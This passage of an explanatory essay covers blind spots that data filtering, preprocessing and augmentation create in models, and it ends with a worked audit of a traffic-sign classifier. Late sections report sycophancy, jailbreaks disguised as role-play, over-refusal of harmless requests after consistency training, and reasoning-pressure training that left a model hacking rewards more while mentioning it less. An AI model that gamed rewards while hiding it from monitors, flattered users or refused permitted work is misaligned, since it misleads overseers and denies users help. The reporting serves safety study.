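If they are right, the model should have trouble with distinctions within the removed subject, and their probes support this. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. Among these filtering studies, this result comes closest to measuring an insensitivity. A developer could train such a model to decline every medical question, but perhaps not to answer questions about one branch while declining questions about the other. The model might also decline the questions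 about two tablets and twenty tablets in the same words.

However, the probes measured internal representations, and nobody compared the models' answers to matched questions. The filter applied only to training data, so the finished model still receives the words of a medical question, and further training could probably restore the distinction. The results may also change with scale. Rathi and Radford point out that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from material in its prompt.

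### Mothers and playgrounds

Filters for image generators have similar side effects. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that removing all images of children from training data, as had been proposed, gave limited protection and also changed generated pictures of other subjects.

They estimate that about 7% of the pictures in CC3M, one of their two datasets, show a child. Their filter caught 94% of these but removed 27% of the whole dataset, so roughly three quarters of the pictures it removed showed no child.

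Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered datasets, keeping the other settings the same. They then prompted each generator 50 times with "woman", "mother" and "playground", and asked people to rate the pictures. With both datasets, filtering made the mothers look older, presumably because mothers pictured with a child tend to be younger. Filtering also made playgrounds harder to generate with the model trained on LAION-Face, but not with the one trained on CC3M. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a detected face, and most faces in playground pictures belong to children. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough empty playgrounds probably remained. With LAION-Face, filtering also made pictures of women and mothers look more like paintings and less like photographs.

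A more precise filter removed some of these effects and created others. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more like paintings. With CC3M, playgrounds became harder to produce, and mothers looked more like paintings. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the researchers compared several concepts and properties across two datasets. But the shift in mothers' ages appeared in both datasets and has a plausible cause. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer relying on it would probably have missed these effects.

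These experiments measured changes in typical output and a loss of ability. They don't show that the generators became insensitive to anything in a prompt. An auditor could test that by asking for pictures of a mother in her twenties and a mother in her fifties, with the same random starting point, and checking whether the apparent age changes. If it does, the filter has shifted the default picture but the generator still responds to age.

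### Whether large models need filters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that quality filters may become unnecessary as training runs grow. Most comparisons of filters fix the amount of computation, which favours the text that teaches the most per token. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the best result that a dataset D can give at any cost:

L*(D) = min ℓ(D, M, N) over all M and N,

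where ℓ is the loss on test text, M is the size of the model and N is the number of training steps. They approximated this minimum by trying many sizes and lengths of training, including runs that went through the same data many times.

The main experiment compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4, with five filtered versions of that sample. The mildest filter kept half of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2%. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough computation, it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever catching up with four of the five.

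The researchers then added deliberately bad text. Documents with their words in random order made small models worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without, except at the largest amount tested, where training ended before the model could catch up. Such documents still contain information about which words tend to occur together. Documents made of random letters did not consistently help, but they did less harm to larger models.

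Mohri and colleagues think large models can tell the two kinds of text apart and keep them from interfering. In support of this, the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on the first word of an ordinary document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order. Training on unwanted text may therefore teach a model to recognise it, as the forum posts did for toxicity.

False statements that look like reliable text would be more harmful, because nothing distinguishes them from true ones. The researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions from four MMLU subjects and found more than ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it. This was only a brief check of one kind of error.

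The practical conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The larger the sample, the more training a model needed before unfiltered text gave better results than a standard filter. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, and estimate that training without a filter would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, and the full collection is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. They agree that filtering still matters when computation is limited. They didn't test later fine-tuning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

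The study measured average loss, so it is not evidence about insensitivity or the loss of particular abilities. In the example of the tablets, ignoring the number raised the loss by only 0.0001 bits, which would be too small to detect in these comparisons. The argument applies to filters meant to improve quality, but not to filters meant to keep a model ignorant of a subject. A developer using a filter of the second kind wants the model not to learn from the removed text, so evidence that large models do learn from it is a reason to keep the filter.

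## Records, specifications and verification, 2018 to 2026

Filtering medicine out of the training data is a deliberate choice about what a model should not know, but a developer who leaves random image flips switched on has usually not decided whether the model should tell left from right. Reviewers can easily miss the resulting blind spot because they compare the model with its specification, which usually lists what the model must respond to and seldom what it may ignore.

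### What a specification leaves out

Suppose the specification for the traffic-sign classifier requires 99% accuracy. Guessing between left and right arrows costs only one percentage point in the earlier example, so a classifier that does this can still meet the requirement. A more useful specification would also state how the answer should respond to particular changes:

| Change to the photograph | Required effect on the answer |
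|---|---|
| Replace a left-arrow sign with a right-arrow sign | It changes from "left" to "right" |
| Take the photograph at dusk instead of noon | None |
| Replace a clean sign with one too dirty to read | It changes to "unreadable" |
| Change the make of the camera | None |

No such table can be complete. If it omits a change, nobody has decided whether insensitivity to that change is a fault, and a test can't settle the question because the tester has no required result to compare with the model's answer.

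Proofs also depend on the specification. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified digit classifier that kept its answers constant, as its proof guaranteed, even when changes to the digits led people to read them differently.

### Why tests must start from raw inputs

Let P be the preprocessing and g the rest of the model. Suppose that two raw inputs become identical, so that P(x) = P(x′). Then

g(P(x)) = g(P(x′))

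for every possible g, because g receives the same thing both times. The same argument applies to any test T that starts from preprocessed inputs, such as a linear probe or a search for metamers. T(P(x)) and T(P(x′)) are equal, so the test cannot separate x from x′. If the test involves random numbers, its results can vary, but they follow the same probability distribution for both inputs.

This also limits accuracy when x and x′ have different correct answers. If the model gives the correct answer for x with probability p, it gives the correct answer for x′ with probability at most 1 − p, so its average accuracy on the pair is at most 50%, however large the model is.

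Auditors therefore have to build their pairs from raw inputs. Suppose a team stores its test photographs in greyscale to save space. An auditor who edits the stored files can make a lamp brighter or darker, but can't produce two lamps that differ only in colour. An ordinary image file can represent about 16.8 million colours and a greyscale file 256 shades, so on average 65,536 colours share each shade. The stored set might contain identical images with different labels, which would be a useful warning, but only if people labelled the original photographs rather than the greyscale versions.

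"Raw" here means the input before any software in the finished product changes it. If a phone app shrinks photographs before sending them to the model, an auditor who sends full-size photographs directly to the model won't detect which details the shrinking removes. Formal verification has the same gap when it covers only the network. A proof about every input the network can receive doesn't show which raw inputs the preprocessing has made identical, so the verifier has to include the preprocessing in the proof or check it separately.

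### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when the relevant information reaches the model, a good test score may not determine how the model uses it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models can still behave differently on other data.

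One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. It has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case numbers reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is approximately

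1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

This gives 30% for the disease with the ten-day infectious period and 4.5% for the other. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the starting value of D determined which solution the fitting procedure found. Solutions that fitted the early data equally well sometimes predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Many genetic variants occur together so often that researchers group them during preprocessing and keep one from each group. A model built this way is exactly invariant to the variants left out. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from British health data, each with a different choice of variants. All predicted about equally well for British participants, but their accuracy for other participants varied much more. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so testing on British participants was little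 help in choosing a model for other participants.

Neural networks can differ just because of their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and no other differences. This table shows their accuracy on ordinary pictures and on several harder sets:

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
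|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on the damaged ones. Even after first training on 300 million other pictures, thirty larger networks still varied much more in accuracy on some kinds of damage than on ordinary pictures.

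The same happened with ten networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For two of the networks, the relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same on four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

Most of these tests measured unwanted sensitivity, but an underspecified pipeline can also fail to determine whether a model learns an invariance. If few test examples depend on a distinction, a model that makes it and a model that ignores it will score similarly. An audit of one model therefore may not apply to a retrained version, even if the configuration file is identical.

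D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that the training task itself rewards. Randomly flipping the arrow signs causes a fault of the second kind, because the best model for the flipped data can't tell left from right, as the earlier derivation showed. Models trained with different seeds should then all have roughly the same blind spot. If only some of them have it, the pipeline doesn't determine whether a model learns the distinction. Retraining with several seeds can help an auditor tell these cases apart.

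D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing required behaviour as a "contract", an explicit statement that a test can prove false. A contract for the arrow signs might require the classifier to classify both photographs correctly in at least 99% of pairs. Paired tests are one type of what they call "contrastive evaluations", which compare outputs on matched versions of an input.

### What the records cover

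An auditor needs to know which steps a pipeline contains. In 2018, researchers proposed two kinds of document that record some of this information. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a list of questions for a dataset's creators to answer. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposes a short document to accompany a finished model.

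The EU's AI Act of 2024 made technical documentation a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (Annex IV), and for general-purpose models (Annex XI). A code of practice from July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form that providers of general-purpose models can use.

| Record | Preprocessing and filtering | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What the creators cleaned, tokenised or removed; whether they kept the raw data; whether their software is available | No separate question |
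| Model card | How the developers preprocessed the evaluation data, including cropping and filtering; the same for training data where possible | No separate question |
| Annex IV | How the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Not named, but part of the training methods and design choices |
| Annex XI | Where the data came from and how the provider curated it, including cleaning and filtering | Not named, but part of the training methods and design choices |
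| Model Documentation Form | A general description of how the provider turned the acquired data into training data | Part of the same description |

None of these records requires a list of the differences that the finished model ignores. The datasheet comes closest to covering hidden invariances, with a question about whether the collection or preprocessing of the data might affect its future uses. A careful developer could answer that greyscale images are unsuitable for reading traffic lights, but only if they had thought of that use.

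Datasheets and model cards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI documentation unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act.

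The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so a provider has to check the amended timetable before treating Annex IV as binding. These duties mostly do not apply to a sign classifier built into a car, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval rules.

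### Whether a list of steps reveals its effects

C4, the web text used to train T5, is a good test of such records because its makers published their filtering rules. The published rules included one about curly brackets, but no warning that T5 would be unable to write database queries. Four years later, Banerjee and colleagues knew about the brackets but still missed other characters that T5 could not handle. The list of banned words was also public, but the unequal removal of different dialects became clear only when Dodge and colleagues examined the removed documents.

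Such an examination isn't easy for outsiders. C4's makers had published the scripts for building the collection but no copy of it, and Dodge and colleagues report that running the scripts costs thousands of dollars. They therefore released three versions: one with all the filters, one without the word list, and one with only the language filter. They recommend documenting where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters excluded. They also recommend giving users a place to report problems, since no single team will find them all.

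A list may also describe a step that did not work as intended. Dodge and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose developers found after training that a bug in their filter had left some benchmark questions in the data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect instead. An auditor might have found the bug by checking a sample of the filter's output, but not by reading a record of the planned filter.

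Many published records contain much less detail than C4's. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* summarises data processing in one sentence, which mentions removing duplicates, safety filtering and quality filtering but doesn't identify the documents removed. Transparency scores don't necessarily provide that detail. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI companies disclose, awards a point for publicly naming the web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, but doesn't measure how the crawling affected the model.

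A detailed list of steps is still valuable because it helps auditors choose what to test. If the list includes horizontal flips, an auditor can test whether the model distinguishes left from right instead of searching for an unknown fault. But the list can't replace testing, because augmentations can interact, and image encoders have become less sensitive to JPEG compression through training whose listed steps didn't include it.

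### An invariance chosen on purpose

Developers sometimes want an invariance and train for it openly. For example, language models tend to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, a fault called sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to make models ignore such opinions. One of their methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work and has three steps:

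1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its response.
2. Add a sentence in which the user says they like one of the wrong answers.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its saved response to the question with the added sentence.

If c is the clean question, w the version with the opinion, and y the saved response, training minimises

−ln p(y | w).

BCT therefore holds the response constant. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, instead holds the model's internal activations constant. It minimises the average of

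‖h(w) − h₀(c)‖²,

where h₀ stands for the activations before training and h for the current ones. The average runs over all layers, but only over the words at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from a run on the clean question into a run on the same question with the user's opinion added. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copied activations. When they copied only one layer, the figure was 65%.

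They tested both methods on MMLU. In this table, "resists" is how often a model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and "accuracy" is its score on the unmodified questions:

| Model | Resists: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
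| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini improved only a little, and its accuracy fell slightly.

These two scores don't establish that the models learned to ignore opinions. The suggested answer was wrong in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to distrust every suggestion would also have scored well. Adding correct suggestions to the test would distinguish ignoring suggestions from distrusting them. If accuracy falls when the user suggests the right answer, the model has learned to answer against the user's opinion instead of ignoring it.

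Irpan and colleagues also trained models to ignore jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT reduced it to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse harmless requests more often. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and from 89.5% to 77.9% for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

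An invariant model would ignore the disguise and answer the harmless request. The extra refusals suggest that Gemini partly learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse, which is a new sensitivity. Every disguised request in training had a refusal as its target, which could explain this. The two sets contain only 105 and 86 requests, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how they selected the training settings. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally include to prevent such refusals, and they expect that adding them would help.

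They warn that consistency training could make a model ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. The training loss has the same weakness as ordinary augmentation: it penalises a changed response even if the added sentence should have changed it. An auditor can check for this by adding opinions and facts in similar wording. Suppose a medicine has a limit of eight tablets a day, and the user asks whether it is safe to take two now:

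| What the user adds | Required effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I think it would be fine." | None |
| "I think it would be dangerous." | None |
| "I have taken none today." | The model says that two are within the limit |
| "I have taken eight today." | The model says that two would exceed the limit |

A model that passes only the first two rows may be ignoring everything the user adds. The auditor should run all four versions before and after consistency training to tell whether the training caused a failure or the model already had it.

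Consistency training has an advantage over an undocumented default because the training pairs record what the developer wanted the model to ignore. But the pairs don't show how far the model has learned to ignore the same things in other sentences.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Training can also weaken the connection between a model's behavior and what it writes about that behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect for training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, looking at reward hacks, which get a high score without doing the task properly.

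Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

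If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Like many blind spots, this problem could escape an ordinary check. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would conclude that the model was hacking less, when it was probably hacking more. The problem was not an input invariance, however, because Google did not compare the model's outputs on two different inputs.

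### An audit of the arrow-sign classifier

An audit of the traffic-sign classifier trained with random flips can combine these methods. The auditor starts by listing every step, including library defaults, and saving a sample of the data after each one. The list should come from the software that ran, since a configuration file can omit steps. The saved samples might already reveal the fault, because some flipped images would show right arrows labelled "left".

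The auditor then predicts which distinctions each step could hide and chooses raw pairs to test them:

| Step | What it could hide | Pair of raw photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates, with mirror images counted as duplicates | Left and right | A left-arrow sign and a right-arrow sign |
| Converting to greyscale | Colour | A blue and a green direction sign of equal brightness |
| Shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels | Small print | A no-parking sign with and without a line giving its hours |
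| Random crops | Plates below a sign | A stop sign with and without an "all way" plate |
| Random flips | Left and right | A left-arrow sign and a right-arrow sign |

For the arrow signs, the auditor could photograph 300 pairs at different junctions, matching each left-arrow sign with a right-arrow sign in similar surroundings. Mirroring a single photograph would be quicker, but it would also mirror the road and any lettering, which could reveal the answer.

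Before testing the model, the auditor runs each pair through the preprocessing. If two photographs of blue and green signs come out identical, the developer has to change the conversion. The arrow signs should remain different. The auditor then gives both photographs to the whole system and counts the pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A classifier that is exactly invariant to left and right classifies half of the signs correctly but none of the pairs. A classifier whose answers are decided at random by tiny differences between photographs gets about a quarter of the pairs correct.

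The auditor also needs pairs of images that should get the same answer, such as one sign at noon and at dusk. These show whether the classifier has a specific problem with arrows or is generally unreliable.

If the arrow pairs fail, the auditor should next retrain without flips and change nothing else. Because results vary between seeds, the auditor might train five classifiers with flips and five without. If all five without flips do better than all five with them, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the classifiers trained without flips still confuse left and right, the auditor should examine the duplicate filter, which may have removed most examples of one kind of arrow.

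Suppose the developer chooses one of the classifiers trained without flips, and it gets all of a fresh set of 300 pairs right. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each pair fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n pairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% upper limit on p, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 300, the limit p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the failure rate were 1% or higher, 300 correct pairs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. With no failures, the limit is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 correct pairs. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

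The calculation depends on how the auditor collected the pairs. Ten photographs of each of 30 pairs of signs are not 300 independent pairs. If all ten photographs of a pair always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%. The pairs also have to be new. If the developer kept adjusting the classifier until it passed a particular set, success on that set no longer supports the 1% limit.

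The limit also applies only to the kind of pair tested. Three hundred correct arrow pairs provide no limit on failures with small print or colour, and pairs photographed in daylight provide none for arrows at night. Testing all four kinds of pair in the table would take 300 pairs of each. For 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once, each limit would have to rise to about 1.5%.

The last step is to record the result where the next developer will find it. For this audit, with invented results, the entry might look like this:

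| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected step | Horizontal flips at 50%, a library default |
| Distinction at risk | Left-arrow and right-arrow signs |
| Test | 300 new pairs from different junctions, in daylight, through the whole system |
| Classifier with flips | 0 pairs correct |
| Classifier without flips | 300 pairs correct; failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence |
| Decision | Keep flips off |
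| Not tested | Night, snow, damaged signs, other cameras |
| Repeat the test when | The data, preprocessing, training settings or random seed change |
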